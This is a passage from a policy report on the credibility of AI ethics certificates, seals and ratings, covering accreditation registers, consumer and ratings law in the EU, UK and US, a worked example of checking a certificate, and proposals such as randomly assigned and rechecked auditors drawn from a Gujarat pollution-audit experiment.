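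The register of suspensions is much shorter, with eight entries, of which six are voluntary, one is financial and one relates to the war in Ukraine. ANAB's *Management Systems Certification Bodies Directory* describes these certifiers as suspended "for not meeting the requirements", then adds in a footnote that suspensions and withdrawals may be voluntary. A reader can't tell which description fits a particular case. American Registration, for example, voluntarily suspended its accreditation for a food safety scheme in October 2024 and gave it up the following May. It may have had too few clients, or it may have had trouble meeting the requirements.

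The registers show that an accreditation can end, and a buyer can use them to find out when a particular certifier lost one. They can't show how strict ANAB is. If its assessors found serious faults at ten certifiers and nine left before ANAB reached a decision, the register would record nine voluntary withdrawals and one withdrawal for nonconformity. The entries would be the same if those nine had left because the work was unprofitable.

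Many of the 72 voluntary withdrawals probably have ordinary explanations and don't conceal failures. Six date from 30 April 2021, when five certifiers gave up accreditation for the same programme, and another five record a single certifier dropping five standards on one day.

No entry in either register mentions ISO/IEC 42001. A third ANAB list shows three applications, all withdrawn voluntarily. One is from the large certifier DNV, which applied for ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in February 2024 and withdrew nine months later. ANAB's directory doesn't list refused applications, so the public can't calculate a refusal rate for certifiers, just as it can't for the companies they certify.

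Accreditation bodies, like certifiers, can fairly say that refusals are rare because applicants correct their faults before the decision. Counts of the faults found and corrected would support this explanation, but ANAB's registers don't include them.

### How false claims come to light

Anyone can copy an accreditation symbol onto a certificate. IAS's *False Claims of Accreditation* lists 47 cases from December 2019 to August 2026. The list includes organisations that IAS had never accredited, former customers that kept using its symbol, and a Chinese certifier that, according to IAS, used another certifier's accreditation number. In one case, the symbol appeared on a gambling company's website.

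Many of the entries begin with words such as "It has come to our attention". In at least one case, someone had written to ask whether a firm was really accredited. IAS evidently relies a good deal on outsiders to notice something odd, which can take years. It cancelled Orange County Calibrations' accreditation in October 2019 and reported in March 2026 that the company's website still showed the symbol.

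IAS typically asks the organisation to remove the symbol and warns the public to check the IAS directory. The entries mention no fines or court cases. After some firms complied, IAS planned to delete several of their entries within 30 days, so the true number of cases is higher than 47.

The most instructive case for buyers of AI certificates is from November 2025. QSI Cert, a certifier in Riyadh, had issued a food safety certificate with the IAS symbol, but QSI Cert wasn't accredited for that standard. A buyer who only checked whether the symbol was genuine could easily have missed the problem. None of the 47 entries concerns an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the same thing could happen if a security certifier starts issuing AI certificates before it is accredited for them.

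### Checking a certificate

Suppose that in December 2026 the vendor of the patient-ranking software sends the hospital an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with an ANAB symbol. The vendor, its certifier and the details below are invented, but the hospital could make the same checks on a real certificate.

| Detail | Entry on the certificate | Where the hospital looks | What it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Certifier's name, address and certificate number | The certifier's website | The certifier exists and issues ISO certificates |
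| Scope | "Development of appointment-booking software" | The vendor's list of products | The ranking software is a different product |
| Accreditation mark | ANAB symbol | ANAB's directory, under ISO/IEC 42001 | The certifier is accredited only for information security |
| Register entry | Number 1187 | The certifier's own register | Number 1187 is valid and belongs to the vendor |
| Dates | Decision on 10 November 2025, expiry on 9 November 2028 | A question to the vendor | The first surveillance audit took place in October 2026 |

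Three of the five checks raise no concerns. A hospital that looked up only the certificate number would have found a valid entry. But the certifier's own register can't show that the certifier lacks the right accreditation, so the hospital also has to search the accreditation body's directory under the exact standard.

The scope is the more serious problem. Even a fully accredited certificate for booking software would give the hospital almost no information about how the vendor manages software that ranks patients. The vendor could ask its certifier to extend the scope, perhaps at the next surveillance audit. The hospital should also ask for the statement of applicability, in which the vendor lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving others out. The certificate has to identify which version of the statement the certifier relied on.

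Certifiers must carry out the first surveillance audit within 12 months of the certification decision, so this one was due by 10 November 2026. If the audit had not taken place by then, the hospital would have had reason to doubt the certificate two years before it expired.

Schellman's directory lets customers search by company, certificate number or standard, and Global ACI links to CertSearch, an international database of accredited certificates. If the certifier has no online register, the hospital can write to it, since accredited certifiers must confirm a certificate's status, standard and scope to anyone who asks, except in rare cases such as a risk to security. The hospital should also report the misused symbol to ANAB, because accreditation bodies rely on such reports.

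### What accreditation leaves out

Accreditation doesn't test whether companies that meet the criteria go on to treat people more fairly. When UKAS announced BSI's accreditation, a BSI executive described a shared commitment to "ensuring that AI systems are developed and used ethically and safely", which goes well beyond what UKAS had checked.

Accreditation bodies respond that somebody else writes the criteria. ANAB's *Artificial Intelligence* describes ANAB's role as overseeing the competence, consistency and impartiality of those who check that companies meet the requirements. This is a reasonable division of labour, since an accreditation body would be badly placed to judge ethics for every industry. But overseeing consistency is part of its job, and the rules require little evidence of it. Certifiers must observe their auditors on site from time to time and review their reports, but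 they don't have to measure how often their auditors agree with each other.

Many of the badges on the market fall outside the accreditation system. ANAB offers AI accreditation only to certifiers of management systems and of people, which excludes marks for AI products, such as CertifAIEd, and ratings, such as the AIQ Score. The restrictions on advice, the two-year waits and the minimum audit times don't bind the sellers of those badges, unless they adopt similar rules themselves. An accredited certifier of management systems would need to be very careful about an agreement like AIQA's with SecureSky, because it isn't allowed to market its services as linked to those of a management-system consultancy.

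ANAB says it develops accreditation programmes as new requirements appear. ISO/IEC 17065 provides general rules for product certifiers, but an accreditation body can't check whether a certifier applies criteria competently until the criteria are clear enough to apply. Meanwhile, an unaccredited badge may still reflect careful work, but buyers have to check that themselves.

Accreditation bodies also depend on fees from the certifiers they oversee. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* notes that the standard is included in ANAB's fee schedule. A certifier that dislikes one accreditation body can try another, just as a company can shop among certifiers. *Quality Accreditation Matters*, in which the certifier A-LIGN explains why it chose ANAB, names three accreditation bodies in the United States alone.

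Several things may reduce an accreditation body's incentive to be lenient with the certifiers that pay it. ANAB belongs to a non-profit organisation and, by A-LIGN's count, accredits more than 3,000 organisations in about 80 countries, so losing any one of them would usually cost it very little. A-LIGN's article also suggests that some certifiers think customers will respect a demanding accreditation body. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011 under an international agreement now run by Global ACI, which UKAS describes as a single replacement for two older agreements. A body that fell short could lose international recognition, which would give its certifiers a reason to leave. But the evaluators come from other accreditation bodies, most of which also depend on fees from certifiers, so they are more likely to notice that a body is badly run than to object to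 how it earns its money.

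## What the law already requires of seals and ratings

Anyone who sells an AI ethics badge must obey the law on misleading claims, even though accreditation is optional. Legislators wrote most of the relevant rules with other marks in mind, such as safety marks on helmets and green labels on packaging. Whether a rule covers an AI badge often depends on who sees the badge.

Suppose the vendor of the patient-ranking software also sells a symptom-checking app to the public. The vendor answers a questionnaire, pays a fee and puts an "ethical AI certified" seal on the web pages for both products, although nobody has tested either one.

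### Marks used without permission

The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005) lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority doesn't have to prove that they influenced anyone. One is displaying a trust mark or quality mark "without having obtained the necessary authorisation". Another is claiming that a public or private body has approved a product when it hasn't, or when the trader is breaking the terms of the approval. For instance, some ISO/IEC 42001 certificates forbid the holder to label products, so a holder that put the mark on an app would be breaking those terms.

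These rules work well against copied logos and lapsed approvals. They don't apply to the vendor's seal, because the vendor paid for it and the company that sold it gave permission to use it.

The directive's broader general rules bar traders from misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics, which include "the results and material features of tests or checks carried out on the product". If ordinary visitors would take the seal to mean that somebody had tested the symptom checker, the vendor could be misleading them. But the authority would have to show that this particular seal gave that impression, and that the impression was likely to affect a decision such as whether to buy. The Swiss survey by Scharowski and colleagues would help with the second point, since respondents were more willing to use an AI after seeing a label.

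This protection covers only consumers, whom the European Union defines as natural persons acting outside their trade or profession, so a hospital buying software does not qualify. Legislators acknowledged in the directive's introduction that some practices hurt business customers, but left those practices for possible later laws. A separate 2006 directive on misleading advertising does protect businesses and also covers false impressions about tests, but it has no list of practices that are always illegal. Most AI ethics badges are aimed at business buyers, so the EU's strictest rules do not apply to much of the market.

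### When an ethics badge is a sustainability label

*Directive (EU) 2024/825 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) bans traders from showing consumers a sustainability label unless a public authority established the label or it is based on a certification scheme that meets set conditions. EU countries have had to apply this rule since 27 September 2026. A sustainability label is any voluntary trust mark that promotes a product, process or business by its environmental *or social* characteristics.

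The directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret it, give "social" a broad meaning. Their examples include respect for human rights, equal treatment, inclusion and "ethical commitments, such as animal welfare". They also treat "responsible" as a claim about more than the environment. A mark for fair or responsible AI could easily count as a sustainability label, at least if its criteria cover discrimination or human rights. A mark for accuracy or cybersecurity fits the definition less well.

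Some features of the directive support a narrower reading. Its title refers to the green transition, its first examples of social characteristics are wages and working conditions, and it doesn't mention AI ethics. Courts can use recitals to interpret the definition, but recitals can't change it. The broader reading still seems more natural, because the definition depends on what the mark promotes and doesn't limit "social" to the treatment of workers. By early December 2026, courts had had only about ten weeks to consider the question, and the answer in each country also depends on the national law implementing the directive.

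If an AI badge is a sustainability label, its scheme must publish its terms and requirements and be open on fair terms to every trader able to comply. The scheme owner must consult experts and stakeholders on the requirements and have a procedure for suspending or withdrawing the label. A third party must monitor compliance, and its competence and independence from both the trader and the scheme owner must be based on recognised standards. The directive gives ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, as an example.

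Independence from the scheme owner is the hardest condition for AI badges, because many owners do the assessments themselves.

| Offer | Who does the checking | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Essentials | An ECI employee | The scheme owner checks its own badge holders |
| TrustArc Responsible AI | TrustArc's staff | The same |
| AIQ certification | AIQA's analysts | The same, and the 250 data points are proprietary |
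| CertifAIEd | Assessors and certifiers authorised by IEEE | They may not be independent enough of IEEE, and only some of the criteria are public |
| AIUC-1 | Separate audit firms | AIUC makes the final decision |
| Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body independent of ISO | The standard is on sale but not free, which may or may not count as public |

The table applies the definition to what each seller has made public. A seller may have unpublished arrangements that would satisfy a court, and the definition matters only if a client shows the mark to consumers. The client, not the seller, breaks the rule by displaying a mark that falls short. The European Union expects a trader to check a scheme's published terms before displaying its label, so a client could be liable for a seal it bought in good faith.

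The legal conditions concern who runs and checks a scheme, and none requires evidence that the scheme works. A scheme could meet them all while passing nearly every applicant and never measuring how often its assessors agree. A mark from a public authority, such as Malta's Mark of Credit, doesn't have to meet them.

Green claims face stricter rules than ethical ones in other ways. The directive bans outright any environmental claim about a whole business that is true of only one of its activities. HireVue's use of a narrow audit shows that AI companies can create the same false impression with ethical claims, but an authority would have to prove that the particular wording was misleading. A trader also needs recognised excellent performance to use the word "eco-friendly", but not to use "ethical". One new ban covers every kind of claim. Traders may not present something the law requires of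 all products in a category as a special feature of their own, which could apply to a badge advertising compliance with duties every competitor also has.

### Ratings as a regulated business

Scores come under different rules from badges. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) governs firms that issue ESG ratings. It defines an ESG rating as an opinion or score on environmental, social or governance factors that uses an established method and defined categories, whatever the provider calls it. A rating of a single governance factor counts. The AIQ Score could well qualify, because it sorts companies into six bands by how well they govern their AI and AIQA markets it to investors. However, the regulation doesn't mention AI governance.

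Most badges fall outside the regulation. It excludes ratings developed exclusively for certification and not aimed at investment decisions, as well as labels that don't disclose a rating. It covers firms outside the EU, such as AIQA in Chicago, only when they distribute ratings under a subscription or other contract to EU financial firms, companies or public bodies, so publishing a score on an American website isn't enough.

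A covered provider needs permission to operate from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, which can inspect it, fine it and withdraw that permission. The provider must publish its methods, main assumptions and limitations. If it combines environmental, social and governance ratings into one number, it must also disclose each rating and its weight, which would reveal uneven results that the total can hide.

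A company about to be rated for the first time gets at least two full working days' notice. It can see the data about itself free of charge and correct factual errors, but it can't influence the method or the result. These rules apply even if the company never asked for a rating, so they would apply to AIQA's planned "shadow" ratings if the regulation covered AIQA.

The rules on conflicts of interest go well beyond what most AI badge sellers have adopted. A rating provider can't also sell consulting, issue credit ratings or audit financial statements from the same legal entity. It can sell insurance only if it keeps the two activities independent and the people who assess a company don't work on the insurance. It needs ESMA's agreement to provide benchmarks, which could affect a rater with its own share index, such as the one AIQA is developing. The people who produce the ratings can't help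 negotiate fees with the companies they rate.

However, the rated company can still choose and pay its rater. The regulation also lets providers choose their own methods, so two authorised firms could disagree as much as the ESG agencies that Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared. Trade secrets stay protected, so a provider might be able to keep its 250 data points private. Small providers based in the EU can start by registering, and for up to three years they are exempt from the ban on combining ratings with consulting.

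The system is too new to have produced results. According to ESMA's *Publication or distribution of ESG ratings by third parties* (2026), larger providers that wanted to continue after 2 July 2026 had to notify ESMA by 2 August and apply by 2 November, while small providers had to notify it by 2 November. Third parties may keep publishing applicants' ratings until ESMA decides on the applications. In *ESG Rating Providers*, ESMA asks new providers to contact it two weeks before they apply.

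### Approval under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, the main European law on AI, has its own check for high-risk systems, called conformity assessment. The provider, or in some cases an outside body, checks the system against legal requirements, including those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. The Act lists triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use, so the hospital's patient-ranking software would need this assessment.

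For most uses on the list, including triage, the provider does the assessment itself. Some biometric systems need a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products under EU law. So does AI in products that already require outside approval, including many medical devices. If the ranking software counts as such a device, a notified body must assess it. Otherwise its CE mark could rest entirely on the provider's own assessment, and a good private certifier might examine it more closely than the law requires.

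A provider can prove in various ways that it meets the Act's requirements, but following a European standard that the European Commission has formally recognised makes this easier. The provider then gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it doesn't.

CEPA reports that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published the first standard designed for this purpose in July 2026. It sets out how providers of high-risk systems should organise and document their quality controls. The presumption will apply only once the Commission recognises the standard, and will cover only those controls. A vendor with a well-documented quality system would still have to show by other means that its software is accurate enough.

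A voluntary badge gives no such presumption, even if its seller calls it "aligned" with the AI Act, and neither does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. CEPA describes ISO/IEC 42001 and the new European standard as overlapping but not interchangeable, since ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management in general and the European standard covers specific legal duties. The records a company collects for a certificate may still help it prepare for those duties. CEPA expects companies to adopt both standards, and warns that small vendors may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors.

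The EU has postponed some of the most demanding duties for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028, which gives vendors more time to prepare. Meanwhile, hospitals that want outside evidence will find private certificates easier to get than an AI Act assessment. A private seal may appear next to a CE mark as long as it doesn't mislead people about what the CE mark means.

### Deceptive seals in the United States

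The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) judges seals under section 5 of the FTC Act, a broad ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and has no list of forbidden marks. Section 5 was the basis of its case against TRUSTe. The FTC considers what reasonable buyers would take a seal to mean, whether that is true and whether it matters to their decision.

The closest precedent for a questionnaire badge is a 2011 case in which the FTC alleged that Tested Green had sold environmental certifications for $189.95 or $549.95 without testing any of the businesses it certified. Two associations that supposedly endorsed Tested Green belonged to its owner. The FTC also accused the company of giving its customers the means to deceive others. American authorities can therefore pursue the seller of a seal as well as the business that displays it. In 2010 the FTC settled with ControlScan, which sold privacy and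 security seals to websites and, according to the complaint, did little or no checking before issuing some of them.

The FTC's most detailed advice on seals is in its Green Guides, which cover only environmental claims but interpret the same law. Under the Guides, a company with a certificate still needs evidence for everything the seal implies. A trade association's logo in a sales brochure is deceptive if it suggests that the association has evaluated the product when the maker is only a member. This would matter to any AI company that presented a membership logo as evidence of an assessment.

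Advertisers also have to disclose a "material connection", a link with an endorser that buyers wouldn't expect and that could affect how much they trust the endorsement. Under the Green Guides, a reasonable certification fee doesn't count as a material connection because buyers expect companies to pay for certification, so the applicant-pays model is not deceptive in itself. Undisclosed shared ownership would be harder to defend.

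The FTC has also acted against claims about AI products. In December 2024 it alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for advertising its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias. In April 2025 it accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had put the figure at 53%. Both companies settled and agreed to have evidence for such claims in future. The symptom checker's vendor would be in a similar position if its seal implied that the app was unbiased and the vendor's only evidence was its own questionnaire answers.

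The FTC has since become more cautious about companies that supply tools to others. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate fake reviews. But Rytr's service also had honest uses, so the decision wouldn't necessarily protect someone who sells empty certificates.

### From NTIA's report to the White House accord

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president, published a report on AI accountability in March 2024. One part of it, *Market Development*, argues that grading or certifying AI systems could help a market for trustworthy AI to grow. Its models are Energy Star, the government label for efficient appliances, and LEED, a private rating for green buildings. It also raises the possibility of Congress protecting certified companies from some lawsuits.

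AI ethics is harder to certify than energy efficiency, which Energy Star covers, because fairness is much harder to measure than a fridge's electricity use. NTIA accepted that gaining enough credibility would be a major challenge, and agreed with 23 state attorneys general that certifiers must be open about how they evaluate systems.

The report did not lead to a federal certificate. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI, and CEPA says that in 2026 the United States relies on existing laws, state rules and voluntary guidance. Companies can follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but there is still no official certification for it.

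New demand for outside assessors came from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies are choosing auditors before those standards are settled.

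The commitments are voluntary and apply to six very large companies that have little in common with the typical buyer of a $349 badge. They could still affect smaller firms if the six start asking their suppliers for similar audits. Breaking a commitment wouldn't automatically be illegal, but a company that falsely told customers it had an outside auditor could face FTC action.

### Britain's choice of assessors over products

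British consumer law has the same two bans on misused marks as EU law. Both are now in the UK Parliament's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, which lists 32 practices that are always unfair and has been in force since 6 April 2025. The UK government's *Unfair commercial practices* gives the example of a safety helmet that carries a kitemark even though it hasn't had the repeat tests needed to renew its certification. An AI company that kept a seal after missing a compulsory annual review would be in much the same position. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the courts can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, according to the UK government's *What businesses need to know about unfair commercial practices*.

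The British list has no equivalent of the EU's ban on labels without a proper certification scheme, so the CMA would have to show that a genuine but empty seal was misleading. The test is how the seal would affect an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and observant. Under the guidance, such a consumer can't be expected to research information that a trader hides, so a vendor couldn't easily argue that patients should have found out about the questionnaire.

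The UK government also wants better assessors. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says more than 524 companies in Britain provide "assurance", a broad term for measuring and communicating whether AI is trustworthy. It acknowledges that the quality of what they sell is unclear, and cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

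The roadmap compares three ways to raise quality:

- **Professional certification** would show that an individual assessor has the necessary skills.
- **Process certification** would cover a particular method, such as a bias audit, wherever an assessor used it.
- **Accreditation** would cover the firm that does the assessment.

The government chose professional certification as the first step, probably starting with AI auditors, whose work is more established than the rest of the field. It saw process certification as slow and expensive, citing a security scheme in which approval takes six months to a year on average. Assessors also combine methods differently for each client, and certifying one method could falsely suggest that experts agree on it. The government thought there were too few standards to accredit firms against, though it considered management systems the most practical place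 to begin. That objection is somewhat weaker now that UKAS has finished its pilot and accredited several certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001.

Better training would help auditors make hard judgements, such as whether patients can challenge a ranking "effectively". It would do less to reduce leniency, because qualified auditors still need clients. More skilled reviewers would not have prevented TRUSTe's missed annual reviews either. A profession could make auditors stricter if it expelled members who signed poor reports and clients then refused to hire them.

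So far the plans are more modest. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* announced in June 2026 that BCS, the professional body for IT, would lead a group for an initial year. The group will develop a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information that assessors need from the companies they assess. UKAS and BSI are members and could both gain from a larger certification market, but the group also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body. techUK's *One year on* reports that work on all three is under way.

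The roadmap does not cover certification of AI products. A British hospital may eventually be able to check whether an auditor is qualified, but the roadmap won't help it judge whether a seal on a piece of software is credible.

### The same seal in each jurisdiction

The vendor's "ethical AI certified" seal would receive quite different treatment depending on where the vendor shows it and to whom.

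| What the vendor does | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the seal and shows it to patients | Always illegal | Always illegal | Deceptive under section 5 |
| Buys the seal and shows it to patients | Probably always illegal if the seal counts as a sustainability label, otherwise illegal if misleading | Illegal if misleading | Illegal if misleading |
| Buys the seal and shows it only to hospitals | Consumer rules don't apply, but misleading advertising is illegal | The same | Illegal if misleading |

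In the second row, the EU case could be the easiest to prove. If a court accepted that an AI ethics seal is a sustainability label, the authority would only have to show that the scheme failed one of the conditions, for example because the seller's own employee had reviewed the questionnaire. The CMA would need evidence of what patients thought the seal meant. The FTC would need that too, but it could also demand the vendor's evidence that the app is ethical in the sense the seal implies, and it could investigate the seller.

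A contract may be more useful to the hospital than any of these laws. The hospital can ask the vendor to state in the purchase agreement what the seal covers, who did the checking and whether anyone tested the ranking software. If those statements turn out to be false, the hospital can bring its own claim without waiting for a regulator.

The vendor could avoid most of the risk by changing the seal to read "questionnaire answers reviewed, product not tested". Few patients could then say it had misled them. In the EU, the seal might still be an illegal sustainability label, because accurate wording doesn't make up for the lack of an independent check.

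## Requirements that could keep certificates meaningful

Laws on misleading claims usually take effect only after a meaningless certificate has reached customers. Other requirements could act earlier by changing who hires the assessor, who rechecks the work and what the public can read afterwards. Researchers have tested one group of these requirements in a large randomised experiment on factory pollution in India.

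### Who chooses and pays the assessor

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of heavily polluting factories since 1996. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. The system had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed a false report. Regulators, auditors and plants nevertheless agreed that the reports were unreliable. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the cost of taking the measurements.

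Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative on all 473 plants in two industrial regions that qualified for these audits. They randomly placed 233 plants in a new system for two years and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
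- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, compared with the $480 or so that plants in the old system reported paying.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' readings earned more.

The colleges also rechecked some plants in the old system. Its auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for one air pollutant, but the colleges found 59%. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut such false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining.

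About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than those in the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants also had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator could cut off their electricity and mostly kept that penalty for extreme cases. A few very dirty plants in the old system also enlarge the 0.21 estimate, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme readings.

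The researchers estimated the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but called these numbers "far from definitive". Gujarat's regulator approved the changes in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the regulator nor the auditors can influence the choice.

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Pollution is also easier to recheck than ethics. A college could take another sample of the same water, but a second assessor who asks whether patients can challenge a ranking "effectively" would only be giving another opinion. Polluting plants also risked losing their electricity, a penalty that a vendor whose software ranks patients badly doesn't face. The effect on assessors' honesty therefore seems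 more likely to carry over to AI than the effect on the companies they assess. The old system's failure also shows that certified auditors and compulsory rotation may not be enough while clients choose and pay their auditors.

A scheme owner could introduce random assignment of assessors without waiting for a law. IEEE already authorises its own assessors and certifiers, so it could charge applicants a fixed fee and choose the assessor for them. But an applicant that objected could buy another company's certificate, whereas Gujarat's plants could not legally opt out. A group of public hospitals could rule this out for its suppliers by accepting only certificates from assigned assessors. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, which would suit complicated software.

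Legislators have mostly kept the applicant-pays model. California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, creates a voluntary system in which the state designates "independent verification organisations" to assess AI. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets them charge the companies they assess market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for passing a company, but the verifier may still hope to be hired again. The EU's Digital Services Act likewise requires large online platforms to pay for their own compulsory audits, which led AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics to ask in *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks* who will audit the auditors.

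### Separating advice from assessment

An assessor who helped design a vendor's complaints process has a reason to find that it works. Accreditation rules already keep certifiers of AI management systems from consulting, and California will apply a similar rule to registered AI auditors from 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), these auditors can't evaluate anything they materially designed, developed or operated for the client. They also can't assign anyone to a matter that person worked on as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.

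However, the same law tells auditors to describe measures that would fix each problem they find, where appropriate. Accreditation rules forbid this, so a firm that does both kinds of work will have to follow opposite rules. California's approach helps small vendors, which get a suggested remedy without paying a consultant. But an auditor that comes back a year later to judge whether its own suggestion worked has a conflict of interest, so a different assessor should do that check.

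No experiment like Gujarat's has tested this point, and a complete ban on advising applicants could leave small ones with problems they don't know how to fix. A scheme owner that gives advice, such as TrustArc or ECI, could start with a less strict rule that an outsider makes the final decision on any client it has advised.

### Repeating a random sample of assessments

Suppose an accreditation body draws 10 of a certifier's 100 certificates at random and has another assessor repeat the work without seeing the first result. If 20 of the 100 companies should have failed, the chance that none of them is among the 10 is:

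80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × … × 71/91 ≈ 0.095

The numbers fall by one each time because each certificate can be drawn only once. The chance of drawing at least one bad certificate is therefore about 90%. The next table shows how that chance changes with the size of the sample and the number of bad certificates.

| Certificates rechecked | Chance of drawing a bad one if 20 of 100 are bad | If 5 of 100 are bad |
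|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 23% |
| 10 | 90% | 42% |
| 20 | 99% | 68% |

The second assessor may not recognise every bad certificate in the sample. If they miss half of them, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 falls from 90% to 66%. Since a sample of 10 contains only two of the 20 on average, most of the bad certificates would stay in use.

One bad result wouldn't prove that a certifier is careless, either. The stricter assessor in the earlier example wrongly passed about 8 in every 100 of its badge holders, and a sample of 10 would include at least one of them 58% of the time. It would be sensible to draw a larger sample before punishing the certifier.

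The main benefit of rechecking certificates is probably deterrence. In the earlier payoff example, a certifier gained by passing a weak applicant if the chance of exposure was below 6%, and the estimated chance was 3%. Rechecking one certificate in ten would raise that chance to about 8%, above the 6% threshold, even if the rechecks missed half the faults. This assumes that a failed recheck hurts the certifier as much as a scandal would, so the accreditation body would have to publish the result or suspend the certifier.

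The Gujarat data offer tentative support. Audit firms whose work the colleges had recently rechecked reported more accurately, even at plants in the old system. But Duflo and colleagues argue that rechecks give only weak incentives if clients still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency keeps bringing in business.

Rechecking 10% of assessments would measure how often assessors agree. If a repeat assessment costs as much as the original, this adds a tenth to the total cost. The assessors would also need a saved copy of the software and evidence, since otherwise they might recheck a newer version.

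*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permanent body for this kind of oversight, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. It would be a non-profit and could revoke an auditor's accreditation, while the government would have the final say on its standards. Brundage works at AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, and several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI, including AIUC.

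### Publishing passes, refusals and withdrawals

Certifiers already know how many applicants they pass, so they could publish the number with little effort. A hospital could then avoid certifiers that pass everyone. But publishing the figures could also backfire, because the applicant chooses the certifier under the applicant-pays model, and a weak applicant could use the figures to seek out those same certifiers.

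It would therefore be safer to publish pass rates alongside the results of rechecks, which could show whether a certifier passes nearly everyone because its applicants are good. Pass rates also need a clear definition. If 100 companies apply, 70 pass, 5 fail and 25 give up before the decision, the certifier could claim a pass rate of 93% by leaving out those that gave up, although only 70% of all applicants passed. ANAB's registers, with their long lists of voluntary withdrawals, show how easily a bad result could go uncounted in this way.

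Accreditation bodies could make these numbers a condition of accreditation. So far, the new laws do not require them. Under SB 813, verification organisations must report each year on their methods and any changes to their funding or governance that affect their independence, but not on how many companies they pass. AB 1405 comes closer to requiring evidence of validity. Auditors must explain the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods, and the state will publish the explanation without trade secrets. An auditor could meet this requirement with a study or a paragraph of opinion, or avoid it by making no such claims.

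*Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, by Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and campaign groups, recommends publishing the outcomes of disciplinary cases. This would help buyers avoid assessors who broke the rules, but it would do little to help them identify assessors who are lenient without breaking any.

### Public reports and scope statements

HireVue's audit and the assessment of Vienna's email sorter both led to claims much broader than what had been assessed. A short public report could make such claims harder to make. For the patient-ranking software, the report would give the version, the hospitals and patients covered, the tests, the results and anything the assessor couldn't examine.

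Companies usually object that a report would reveal their secrets. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers and product-testing laboratories under carefully controlled terms. They suggest that in an AI audit, some material could stay on the company's premises, where a few members of the audit team would read it under a strict confidentiality agreement.

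Their proposal would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full version. If the company helps decide what to remove, though, a hospital can't be sure the published version includes every important problem.

Certification schemes could reduce this risk by allowing the company to remove secrets from the report but not to block it. They could also adopt a safeguard from SB 813, under which a verification organisation that redacts a document it files under the law must describe what it removed and why, and keep the missing information for five years.

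AB 1405 requires auditors to state the limitations of their work, including gaps in their access and anything within the scope that they didn't assess. But they give this report to the audited company, and the law doesn't require the company to publish it, so the company could quote only the most favourable sentence in a press release. A scheme owner could prevent this by making its licence for the mark require a line beside it, such as "Booking software, version 4, documents reviewed, May 2026". This would cost almost nothing, and a hospital considering a different product from the same company would see immediately that the mark doesn't cover it.

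### Expiry when the system changes

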